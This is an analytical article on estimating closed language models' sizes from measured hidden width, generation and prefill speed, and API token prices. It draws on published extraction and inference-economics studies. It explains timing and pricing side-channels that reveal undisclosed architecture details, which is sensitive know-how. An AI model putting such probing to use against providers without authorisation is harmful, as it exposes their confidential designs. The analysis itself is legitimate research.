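DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, is hard to describe with one total and one active parameter count. Most prompt tokens pass fully through only the first half of its 40 layers, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token. Its total of 748 billion parameters includes 196 billion in Engram, a memory of which the model uses only a small part at a time, but DeepSeek usually quotes only the other 552 billion. Published totals can also differ slightly between releases of the same model. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware and models, records 1.6 trillion parameters for the preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.7 trillion on the model card of the August 2026 release.

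### Reading 4,096 as seven billion

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden dimension of about 4,096. Most known transformers of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo probably has a similar number of active parameters. They argued that any other count would make the model abnormally narrow or wide, and that such models often perform worse. They added that its total parameter count could be much higher if it is a mixture of experts.

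Their first argument was a fair description of the dense models of the time. GPT-3 6.7B, LLaMA 7B, Pythia-6.9B and XGLM 7.5B, from three different developers, all have a width of 4,096. The argument about performance is weaker, because both Kaplan et al. and Liu and Gore found that loss changed little with model shape.

The exception should also be wider than they made it. They applied it only to the total parameter count and treated 7 billion as a good guess for the active count in either case. Later mixture-of-experts models with a width of 4,096 have 13, 17 and 22 billion active parameters. These models came out after gpt-3.5-turbo and may be poor guides to how OpenAI built models in 2023 and early 2024, but they show that a width of 4,096 doesn't imply 7 billion active parameters.

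The width of 4,096 was itself a guess, and a small error in it changes the estimate substantially, because parameter count grows with the cube of the width when the ratio of width to depth is fixed. A width of 4,608 also fits the measurement. At a ratio of 128, it would mean 36 layers and 9.2 billion parameters, 42 percent more than for 4,096. A dense model could reach the reported 20 billion parameters with 99 layers at a width of 4,096 or about 78 at 4,608. The 99-layer model would be slightly deeper for its width than any in the GPT-3 series, while the 78-layer model would be within the series' range.

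Seven billion parameters is therefore a reasonable central guess for gpt-3.5-turbo if it is a dense model. If its width was at most 4,650 and its width-to-depth ratio at least 43, a dense model could have as many as 28 billion. If it is a mixture of experts, the width does not usefully limit the total parameter count.

### What the width can still establish

A measured width is more useful for ruling out candidate models than for identifying the right one. GPT-3 175B has a hidden dimension of 12,288, so the version of gpt-3.5-turbo that Finlayson and colleagues measured can't be a fine-tuned copy of it. It also can't plausibly be any other dense model with 175 billion parameters, because a model of that size would need about 670 layers at a width of 4,650. These conclusions hold whether the true width was 4,096 or 4,608.

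A change in width also shows a change of base model, the network a developer trains from scratch before adapting it for customers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters' values but not the network's shape. Carlini and colleagues found a width of 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, which showed that babbage-002 was a different network and not an update of babbage. Babbage-002 may or may not be smaller, depending on its number of layers, which is unknown. With 24 layers it would have about 0.7 billion parameters excluding embeddings, but with 48 it would have 1.4 billion, slightly more than babbage. Finlayson and colleagues propose repeating the measurement over time to alert customers to such replacements. Doing so would have revealed the change from DeepSeek's V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, in which the width rose from 4,096 to 5,120 even though the version number suggested a minor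 update.

An unchanged width is much weaker evidence about whether a model was replaced. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have the same width, so a customer who compared only widths would not notice a switch from one to the other. To detect it, the customer has to compare the output subspaces.

The width is more informative when combined with an estimate from another source. Suppose a model has a width of 4,096 and its recall of obscure facts suggests at least 300 billion total parameters. A dense model of that size and width would need almost 1,500 layers, so the model is almost certainly a mixture of experts. If its generation speed suggests between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, the table can help narrow that range. The four models in the table with that width use between 6.7 and 22 billion active parameters, which makes the upper half of the speed estimate doubtful, though four models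 are too few to exclude it. A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter for each training token, so any remaining uncertainty in the active count carries over proportionally to the compute estimate.

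## Generation speed as evidence of active parameters

Customers can no longer extract a frontier model's hidden size through its API, but they can still measure how fast it generates text. Larger models are generally slower, so speed is evidence of how many parameters a model uses per token, which hidden size alone doesn't determine. Estimating a parameter count from speed requires assumptions about the provider's hardware and how the provider runs the model, and different assumptions can change the estimate severalfold.

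### The limit set by memory bandwidth

A model's parameters sit in memory attached to a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. The chip's arithmetic units have room for only a small part of the model at a time, so they must read the parameters again for every new token. imec's *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research centre, notes that moving this data almost always takes longer than the arithmetic when a model generates text. The time per token *t* therefore can't be shorter than the time needed to read the parameters:

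$$
t \ge \frac{pN}{B}
$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters read, *p* is the number of bytes per parameter and *B* is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the hardware can read per second.

Suppose a provider runs a dense model with 200 billion parameters on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, generating each token requires reading 200 gigabytes. Each chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so the eight together can read 26.8 terabytes a second. Reading all the parameters once takes at least 7.5 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 134 tokens a second.

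An outsider can work backwards from generation speed to parameter count. Someone who measured 134 tokens a second and knew the hardware would conclude that the model reads at most 200 billion parameters per token. But on eight chips that each read 8 terabytes a second, as Nvidia's newer B200 does, the same speed would allow about 480 billion. Both limits double if the parameters are stored in 4 bits and halve if they are stored in 16. An outsider who doesn't know the chip or the format can therefore only place the limit between 100 and 960 billion.

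The number of chips is also unknown. Claude Fable 5.2 generates 98 tokens a second. At 8 bits per parameter, that speed allows up to 650 billion active parameters on eight B200s, but up to 5.9 trillion on a rack of 72.

Generation speed can rule out a very large model only when it is high. A provider may choose to run a small model slowly, so a low speed doesn't set a lower limit on size, and it doesn't set a useful upper limit either. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes and need 24 milliseconds to read all of it, so any model that fits in their memory could reach about 42 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists speeds between 41.9 and 44.7 tokens a second for that model at Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Google and Amazon. If groups of eight H100s produced those speeds, the speeds would show little more than that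 the model fits in the chips' memory.

### Batches bring in the total parameters

Providers rarely run a model for one customer at a time. They combine many requests into a batch, read the parameters once and produce one new token for each request. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time per token for a dense model on one chip as

$$
t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B}, \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)
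$$

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The longer of the two times counts because the chip can read and calculate simultaneously. On an H100 they are equal at a batch of about 300. Up to that point, extra requests add almost nothing to the time for a dense model with short prompts.

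A mixture-of-experts model behaves differently. For a single request, the chips read only the experts that the router picks, so the speed limit depends on active parameters. In a batch, different requests need different experts. If the router picks every expert equally often and independently, the expected share of experts that the chips must read is

$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^{b}
$$

where *s* is the number of experts divided by the number used per token. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of its 256 routed experts, so *s* is 32. Those experts have about 654 billion parameters, and the rest of the model has about 17 billion. The speed limits below assume 8-bit parameters and eight chips of 8 terabytes a second.

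| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Parameters read | Maximum tokens a second per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 38 billion | 1,700 |
| 10 | 27% | 195 billion | 328 |
| 32 | 64% | 434 billion | 147 |
| 100 | 96% | 644 billion | 99 |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 671 billion | 95 |

With a batch of 100 requests, the chips read 17 times as many parameters as a single request needs. Real routers favour some experts over others, which reduces this effect, but the requests would have to be very similar to avoid most of it.

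Economical providers use batches much larger than 100. *Reiner Pope*, a Dwarkesh Podcast lecture by the head of the chip company MatX, calculates that reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic when the batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. Pope uses a ratio of 8 for a DeepSeek model, which gives a batch of 2,400 requests. DeepSeek-V3's published parameter counts give a ratio of 18 and a batch of more than 5,000.

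Below that balance point, the time to read nearly all the parameters determines generation speed. Above it, speed depends on the time for arithmetic on the active parameters, which also grows with the batch size. An outsider who doesn't know the batch size can't isolate the active parameter count in either case. For a mixture-of-experts model that a provider runs economically, generation speed may be better evidence of total parameters than of active ones.

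### Other influences on speed

To produce a token, the attention layers need information about every earlier token, in the form of keys and values. The hardware stores these in the KV cache. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch means more data to read.

*How fast can an LLM go?* considers a model with about 70 billion 8-bit parameters, serving 64 requests at once, averaging 1,536 tokens each, on hardware that reads 6.7 terabytes a second. Each step reads 69.3 gigabytes of parameters and 16.1 gigabytes of cache. This takes 12.75 milliseconds, so each request gets 78 tokens a second. An outsider who ignored the cache would estimate the model's size at 85 billion parameters, 23 percent too many.

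The error grows with longer prompts. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, must read 36 gigabytes of cache to generate each token for a request of 100,000 tokens. With more than seven such requests in a batch, the caches take up more memory than the parameters, even if the parameters are stored at 16 bits. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth as much per token. Short prompts therefore give better evidence of a model's size.

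Splitting a model across chips adds another delay, because the chips have to combine their partial results several times in each layer. Even a tiny exchange takes a minimum time, which Erdil puts at 6.8 microseconds for H100s. Four exchanges in each of 80 layers therefore take at least 2.2 milliseconds per token. Adding chips can't remove this delay, so it alone would keep such a model below about 460 tokens a second.

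Speculative decoding causes a different problem, because it lets a model produce several tokens for each reading of its parameters. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps those before the first rejection and replaces the rejected token. The procedure leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged. If each proposal has a probability *a* of acceptance and the draft model proposes *k* tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

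$$
\frac{1 - a^{k}}{1 - a}
$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, each pass gives 3.4 tokens, though the draft model also takes some time. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. By his calculations, speculative decoding would raise the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost per token. An outsider who assumed one token per pass would estimate about half the true size. The measured speed doesn't give even an upper limit on size unless the outsider knows how many tokens each pass yields. The acceptance rate also depends on the prompt, so the same model can seem smaller when its output is easy to predict.

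Paid fast modes combine several of these effects. Patel, the podcast's host, asked how companies could offer 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. Pope attributed this mainly to smaller batches and said speculative decoding might also contribute.

### Erdil's model of inference economics

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, built a model that combines these effects to predict speed and cost. Its inputs are the network's dimensions and number format, the prompt length, and the chip's specifications and rental price. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, lists the four kinds of time the model accounts for: arithmetic, memory access, data transfer between chips and fixed delays. The model then searches over batch sizes and numbers of chips for the fastest arrangement at each cost per token. The result is a curve, because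 a provider can run the same language model quickly at high cost or slowly at low cost.

A simplified version for dense models shows how speed depends on size. With *G* chips, the time per token is about

$$
t \approx 2Lrh\left(\sqrt{G} - 1\right) + \frac{pN}{GB}
$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* is the number of exchanges per layer, *h* is the delay for one hop between chips and *B* is now the bandwidth of one chip. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond some number of chips the model becomes slower. For a large model, the shortest possible time is approximately

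$$
t_{\min} \approx 3\,(Lrh)^{2/3}\left(\frac{pN}{B}\right)^{1/3}
$$

Using four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, Erdil finds that Llama 3 70B at 16 bits would run fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second.

Larger models usually have more layers too. Erdil assumes that depth is proportional to the fourth root of the parameter count, which roughly fits one published series of dense models. The depth term then contributes *N*<sup>1/6</sup> and the reading term *N*<sup>1/3</sup>, so the time is proportional to their product, the square root of *N*.

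If one model runs at half the speed of another, the square-root rule implies that it is four times as large, rather than twice as large as under the simple bandwidth limit. A 20 percent error in the ratio of speeds also becomes a 44 percent error in the ratio of sizes. The chip's bandwidth matters less, because speed depends only on its cube root. In the earlier example, moving from 3.35 to 8 terabytes a second per chip would raise the size allowed at a given speed from 200 to about 360 billion parameters if the exchange delays stayed the same, compared with 480 billion under the simple limit.

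Erdil compared the rule with measurements on Google's PaLM models and with the speeds of commercial providers running Llama 3. Working backwards from those figures, with the smallest model in each family as the reference, gives these size estimates:

| Model | Measurement | Reference model | Estimated size | True size | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 13 ms per token | PaLM 8B, 4 ms | 85 billion | 62 billion | 1.36 |
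| PaLM 540B | 32 ms per token | PaLM 8B, 4 ms | 512 billion | 540 billion | 1.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 150 tokens a second | Llama 3 8B, 400 tokens a second | 57 billion | 70 billion | 1.23 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule predicts 56 tokens a second, which Erdil considered consistent with the leading providers' speeds.

These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. All the models were dense, each estimate started from a smaller model in the same family, and Erdil knew the type of hardware. He left out Groq, a company that runs models on its own chips with up to 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth each. Groq was generally two to three times faster than the best provider using Nvidia chips, so an outsider unaware of the different hardware would have underestimated the size of a model on Groq by a factor of four to nine. Erdil also warns against making too much of the agreement, because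 several effects that the simple version ignores should make large models slower than the rule predicts, and they seem to cancel out in practice.

Even with 8-bit parameters, the full model reproduced the leading provider's speed and price for Llama 3 70B only when Erdil assumed speculative decoding. To predict which point on the curve a provider would choose, he also had to set how much customers value speed, and he picked the value that made the predictions agree with market data. His conclusion that the model works without fitting is therefore too strong for these predictions.

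They also show that speed is a poor way to tell models of different sizes apart. The predictions below assume H100s and speculative decoding. The GPT-4 row uses an architecture that SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 and OpenAI has not confirmed.

| Model | Total parameters | Predicted tokens a second | Chips | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 107 | 7 | 136 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 116 | 54 | 247 |
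| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 61 | 8 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | about 1.8 trillion | 61 | 100 | 213 |

DeepSeek-V3 is slightly faster than a dense model with about a tenth of its parameters, largely because in the calculation it runs on nearly eight times as many chips. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B have the same predicted speed, although their total sizes differ by more than a factor of four. Their predicted costs differ by a factor of 3.5, which is a reason to consider price as well as speed.

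### Epoch AI's estimates of December 2024

Epoch AI had already used an internal model of this kind to estimate the size of closed models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion total parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

Erdil based his GPT-4o estimate on GPT-4, which he assumed had 1.8 trillion parameters. He plotted speed against cost for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, at 3 dollars per chip-hour. OpenAI served the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for 10 dollars per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost 30 dollars per million. The curves implied that a model comfortably exceeding 100 tokens a second at GPT-4o's price would be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, depending on OpenAI's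 profit margin. That is 225 billion parameters, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion. He wrote that this figure could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

The square-root rule gives a rough check on how much of this came from speed. If GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4, the rule implies that GPT-4o, given its higher speed, was 3.3 to 7.4 times smaller, with 240 to 540 billion parameters. The rule is meant for dense models and the assumption about GPT-4 Turbo is a guess, but the result suggests that GPT-4o's lower price lowered Erdil's estimate.

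Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less well supported, and he called it a guess and gave no numerical range. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens a second for 15 dollars per million output tokens. A very well-optimised service might have run GPT-4 at that speed and price, but without making a profit. Since Anthropic presumably did make a profit on each token, Erdil concluded that Sonnet was significantly smaller than GPT-4. He also considered that Sonnet's speed barely fell with 100,000 tokens of context.

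Both figures depend on the unconfirmed size of GPT-4, and any error in that size produces a proportional error in the GPT-4o estimate. The method also treats GPT-4o as a smaller copy of GPT-4. A model with a different number of experts, or a different share of them active, could have matched GPT-4o's speed and price with a different total parameter count.

### Tests on models of known size

The obvious way to test speed-based estimates is to time many open-weight models through commercial APIs, estimate each one's size without using its published dimensions, and report the errors. No published study seems to have done this. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an uncertainty of a factor of two or more for estimates from speed and price, because they depend on hardware, batching, number formats and serving software. Li takes this figure from Epoch AI's work and doesn't test it,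 so it is expert judgement. The batching calculation for DeepSeek-V3 shows that the error could be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model.

A narrower comparison supports the same conclusion. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran two open-weight Alibaba models on a single H100. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, produced 4,618 tokens a second, while the dense Qwen3-4B produced 12,767. These must be totals over many simultaneous requests, since reading 4 billion 16-bit parameters takes 2.4 milliseconds, which would limit a single request to about 420 tokens a second.

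The mixture-of-experts model was 2.8 times slower, though it should have been about a third faster if throughput depended only on active parameters. The two networks differ in more than their experts, and Verma cautions that a comparison like this can't isolate the effect of one part of the design. But it shows that an outsider who inferred active parameters from throughput could rank two models in the wrong order.

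### Timing the prompt instead of the answer

Response time also includes the time spent processing the prompt, called prefill. With a long prompt, the hardware can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic usually takes longer than memory access. In principle, this makes prefill time better evidence of active parameters than generation speed.

A customer can separate the two by varying the lengths of prompts and answers. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) applies this to Mercury 2, a closed model from Inception Labs, by fitting the formula

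$$
T = \alpha n_{\text{in}} + \beta n_{\text{out}} + \gamma
$$

to total response times *T*. Here *n*<sub>in</sub> counts the prompt tokens that the provider hasn't already processed and cached, and *n*<sub>out</sub> counts the generated tokens. The constant *γ* absorbs network delays and other fixed costs. The generation speed is 1/*β*. For Mercury 2, that speed is especially hard to convert into a size, because the model generates text by diffusion, which can settle several tokens in one pass.

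Ellis and colleagues use prefill time in the second part of NightVision, their method for inferring a model's dimensions without logit bias. They send long prompts that require almost no output, and use reference models to learn how prefill time depends on architecture. They apply this relation to the target to estimate its depth, then calculate its total parameters from the estimated width and depth, assuming a dense LLaMA-style network.

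This assumption makes the total unreliable for a model that might use experts, since a dense formula misses most of DeepSeek-V3's parameters even with the correct width and depth. At a given depth, overestimating the width by 23 percent, NightVision's average error, raises the parameter count by about half. The reference models' timing relation must also hold on the target's hardware and software, which an outsider can't inspect.

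### What long prompts reveal about attention

In 2026, Epoch AI used prefill time to study a different property, how a model's attention handles long prompts. In full attention, every token attends to all earlier ones, so doubling the prompt length quadruples the attention work but only doubles the work done with the parameters. Several alternatives reduce this quadratic work. Sliding-window attention restricts some layers to recent tokens, sparse attention selects only some earlier tokens, and linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary.

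The researchers sent prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, with reasoning switched off, and asked for a one-word answer. They recorded the time to the first token. Every prompt began with the same passage of about 2,050 tokens, which the provider had cached. This greatly reduced the variation between requests, possibly by sending them to the same machines. They then fitted the curve

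$$
T = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^{2}
$$

where *x* is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A positive *γ* means that each additional token takes longer than the last. The table gives times in seconds. For the Claude models, the last two columns come from a straight-line fit, so the values don't change with length.

| Model | *β* | *γ* | Time for 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | Time for 10,000 more tokens, at 1 million |
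|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 0.071 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 0.136 | 0.324 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | 0.218 | 0.218 |

The lines for the two GPT-5.6 models clearly curve, while Sonnet's is almost straight. Two other statistical methods, which assume that queueing can only add time, gave the same result. Epoch AI concluded that full attention contributes much less to Claude's long-prompt processing than to GPT's. The evidence is weaker for Opus, whose timings were so noisy that the 95 percent interval for *γ* runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes the estimate for Terra.

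GPT-6 Astra also showed strong curvature in later measurements. But *γ* was 59 percent lower in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI may have changed its attention design or how it serves long prompts between those versions.

The linear part of the work takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so *β* can be used to estimate active parameters only if the number of chips is known. If eight H100s processed Terra's prompts at half their peak 8-bit rate, its *β* of 5.5 seconds per million tokens would correspond to 22 billion active parameters. With 64 chips at the same efficiency, it would correspond to 177 billion.

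Comparing two models doesn't solve this problem, because which one is faster can depend on the length of the prompt. With a prompt of about 50,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.34 seconds to begin its answer and GPT-6 Sol took 1.32. At 850,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol was faster, taking 15.1 seconds while GPT-6 Sol took 17.4.

Dividing *β* by *γ* cancels out the number and speed of the chips, but the ratio can't be used to recover the hidden dimension because the mix of attention types is unknown. In a dense transformer with full attention in every layer, the linear and quadratic parts take equal work when the number of tokens in the prompt is about 12 times the hidden dimension. They are equal for Terra at 690,000 tokens and for Sol at 1.1 million, which would imply hidden dimensions of about 58,000 and 93,000, compared with 16,384 for Llama 3 405B. The implied dimensions are so implausible that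 OpenAI's models very probably don't use full attention in every layer either, unless the hardware runs attention far more efficiently than everything else. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use sliding windows in some layers.

### How a provider could mask the signal

The simplest way to hide a model's speed is to hold back finished tokens and release them at a fixed rate. If a provider released the output of all its models at 50 tokens a second, customers couldn't distinguish them by generation speed. Under the bandwidth limit, the delay would only raise the largest size consistent with a model's observed speed.

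Random delays would work less well. They can only add time, so a tester can repeat a request and use the fastest responses, or fit a statistical model that allows for extra delay. A fixed delay at the start of each answer wouldn't help much either, because it changes the constant in a fit but not the time per token. A delay proportional to the length of the prompt or answer is much harder to remove, because it looks the same as extra computation.

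To make a model seem smaller, a provider has to generate tokens faster, for example by using more chips, smaller batches or speculative decoding. This usually costs money, but customers value speed, so providers have ordinary commercial reasons to do it.

Providers can also unintentionally hide differences in size by designing their services around a target speed. A provider can meet such a target with a small model on a few chips or a large one on many, and the customer would see the same speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, a 2026 estimate of how much text AI hardware can produce, assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. Epoch AI based its calculations on the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and acknowledged that it knew little about the architecture of closed frontier models.

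## Token prices as evidence of size

A provider can run a large model as fast as a small one by using more chips, but it has to pay for them. Prices may therefore reflect a difference in size that speed conceals. An estimate from price takes two steps, one from price to serving cost and one from serving cost to parameters. The first relies on a simple identity:

$$
\text{price} = \text{serving cost} + \text{margin}
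$$

Serving cost is what the provider spends to process the tokens, mainly on chips. It rises with the number of parameters, but it also depends on hardware prices, prompt length and utilisation (the share of the chips' capacity that does useful work). The margin is the price minus the serving cost, and it is negative if the provider sells at a loss.

### From operations to dollars

Input tokens allow the simplest calculation, because their cost depends mostly on arithmetic, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. The cost of a million input tokens in dollars is then

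$$
c = \frac{2N \times 10^{6}}{uC} \times \frac{r}{3600}
$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *C* is the chip's peak number of operations per second, *u* is the utilisation and *r* is the rent for one chip per hour.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, has the same 37 billion active parameters, so processing a million input tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At half that rate, the work takes 74 seconds and costs 4 cents if the chip rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek charged 55 cents for the same number of tokens. An outsider who assumed this hardware and no profit margin would have concluded that R1 had about 495 billion active parameters, 13 times the true number.

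DeepSeek later published enough data to divide this gap between cost and margin. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reproduces its figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1. The system processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens, at a cost of $87,072 if each chip rents for $2 an hour. A server with eight chips handled 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second. These rates match the total cost only if the input rate includes the 56 percent of input tokens that DeepSeek had already processed and cached, which need little new work. If the whole input cost falls on the other 44 percent, the results are as follows, per million tokens:

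| | Cost from arithmetic alone | Cost from DeepSeek's figures | R1's price | Price divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, not cached | $0.04 | $0.14 | $0.55 | 4.0 |
| Output | $0.04 | $0.30 | $2.19 | 7.3 |

The real input cost is more than three times the simple estimate, which corresponds to a utilisation of 15 percent instead of 50 percent. Output tokens require the same arithmetic as input tokens but cost about twice as much, because of the time spent reading memory.

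At R1's prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, or 6.5 times the cost. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", partly because it charges for only some of its services. The cost figure covers only chip rental, so the ratio isn't the company's profit margin.

Even the cost of serving one model on one type of chip can vary. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports measurements on real hardware in which the cost depends on the rental contract and falls when the provider answers each user more slowly.

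### One model, many prices

Many companies host the same open-weight models, so it is possible to observe how margins and costs vary while size stays fixed. Scher compared these companies' prices in *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, published in March 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The data came from Artificial Analysis in December 2024 or January 2025. Each price is for a million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token. Scher spent only a few days on the project and called it "a shallow dive".

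| Model | Cheapest host | Median | Most expensive host | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | about $0.70 | $2.90 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | about $3.50 | $9.50 | 10.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | $0.60 | not given | $3.00 | 5.0 |

The most expensive host of the 70-billion-parameter Llama charged three times as much as the cheapest host of the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Someone comparing prices from different companies could easily rank two models by size in the wrong order.

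Scher suggests several reasons for the spread. Hosts differ in hardware, software, speed, reliability and maximum prompt length, and some may store the parameters in fewer bits without telling customers. A company that already buys other services from Amazon or Microsoft may also use the models they host without looking for a cheaper host.

Prices from a single host follow size much more closely. On Deep Infra, a low-cost provider, a linear fit to model size explained 90 percent of the variation in dense models' prices. Even there, models with about 70 billion parameters cost between $0.20 and $0.36. The gap was wider on Amazon's Bedrock service, which charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size.

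To get closer to cost, Scher took the lowest price any host charged for each of nine dense models. Competition should push that price towards the cost of serving one more token, if the cheapest host isn't losing money. The prices rose almost linearly with parameter count, starting from a fixed part of about 3 cents and adding 2 cents for every ten billion parameters.

Scher then used this line to calculate the largest dense model that a host could serve at a closed model's price without a loss:

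| Closed model | Price | Largest dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | $4.38 | 2 trillion |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $0.75 | 332 billion |
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 217 billion |

Scher expected all of these estimates to be too high, except perhaps the one for Gemini. Epoch AI's estimates from speed and price were a seventh of this maximum for Sonnet and a tenth for GPT-4o. The two largest figures also come from extending the line well beyond 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense model whose price Scher reports.

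A mixture-of-experts model can be plotted against such a line by either its active or its total parameters, so Scher plotted five of them both ways. For three, the dense model with the same price had a size between the two counts, and Scher judged that it was usually nearer the total. The other two cost more than even their total size would predict. One of these may have been DBRX, which Scher suspected was overpriced and which had only two hosts and a restrictive licence.

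The position within that range is uncertain. Scher excluded an offer of DeepSeek-V3 at $0.25 because the host used 8-bit parameters, but DeepSeek released the model in 8-bit format. At $0.25, the line gives a dense equivalent of about 100 billion parameters, much closer to the model's 37 billion active parameters than to its total of 671 billion.

### Mark-ups on closed models

The same line gives a rough estimate of a closed model's mark-up if its size is assumed. For GPT-4, Scher relied on unconfirmed reports about its architecture and another analyst's calculation that such a model should cost as much to serve as a dense model with 950 billion parameters. GPT-4's launch price of $37.50 was 18 times the cost implied by the cheapest hosts' prices. The ratio was 4.5 using prices from Together.AI, another host, and 2 using Microsoft Azure's. All three ratios are inflated because serving had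 become cheaper since GPT-4's launch, and Scher settled on a mark-up of between 1 and 10.

Anthropic's accounts put a firmer limit on its average mark-up. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, which covers both training and serving. Revenue was therefore 1.8 times this combined spending. Its ratio to serving costs alone was higher, but the public figures don't show by how much. This ratio is an average across subscriptions and API sales, so the mark-up on a particular model could be very different.

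The ratio also moves for reasons unrelated to model size. Sacra, which analyses private companies, calculates from the filing that the ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported in June that internal optimisations had reduced OpenAI's inference costs by more than half.

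Closed models also face less direct competition, since no rival can host the same parameters. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of usage on Azure and the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that open models cost 90 percent less than closed ones of equal measured intelligence. Some of this tenfold gap may exist because the closed models are larger, so it doesn't measure their mark-up. Even so, using open-weight prices to calibrate size estimates for closed models is risky.

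### A regression from price to parameters

Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti used such a calibration in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, which they presented at Ital-IA, a national AI conference in Rome, on June 18 and 19, 2026. The paper is on an author's website, but searches did not find it in published proceedings.

Their data came from LLM Stats, a public database that listed about 276 models on April 20, 2026. The paper doesn't state how many of these had both a known size and a price. After removing one outlier, the researchers fitted a power law that predicts the input price *c* from the parameter count *n*:

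$$
c = a\,n^{b}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad n = \left(\frac{c}{a}\right)^{1/b}
$$

The fit explained 46 percent of the variation over the whole period. Separate fits explained 53 percent for models from 2024, 45 percent for 2025 and 58 percent for 2026. The ordinary correlation between price and size rose from 0.38 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2026. Premoli and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that prices were coming to reflect size more closely, but a change in which models the database covered could also explain the rise.

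They found exponents below 1 in every year, so price rises more slowly than size. The paper doesn't print the exponents, but its estimates imply about 0.33 for 2025 and 0.5 for 2026. The second equation then makes size proportional to the cube of the price in 2025 and to its square in 2026, with drastic results for closed models:

| Model | Curve | Input price | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
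| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.23 to 11.7 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2025 | $21.00 | 144,560 trillion | 20,302 to 1,029,328 trillion |
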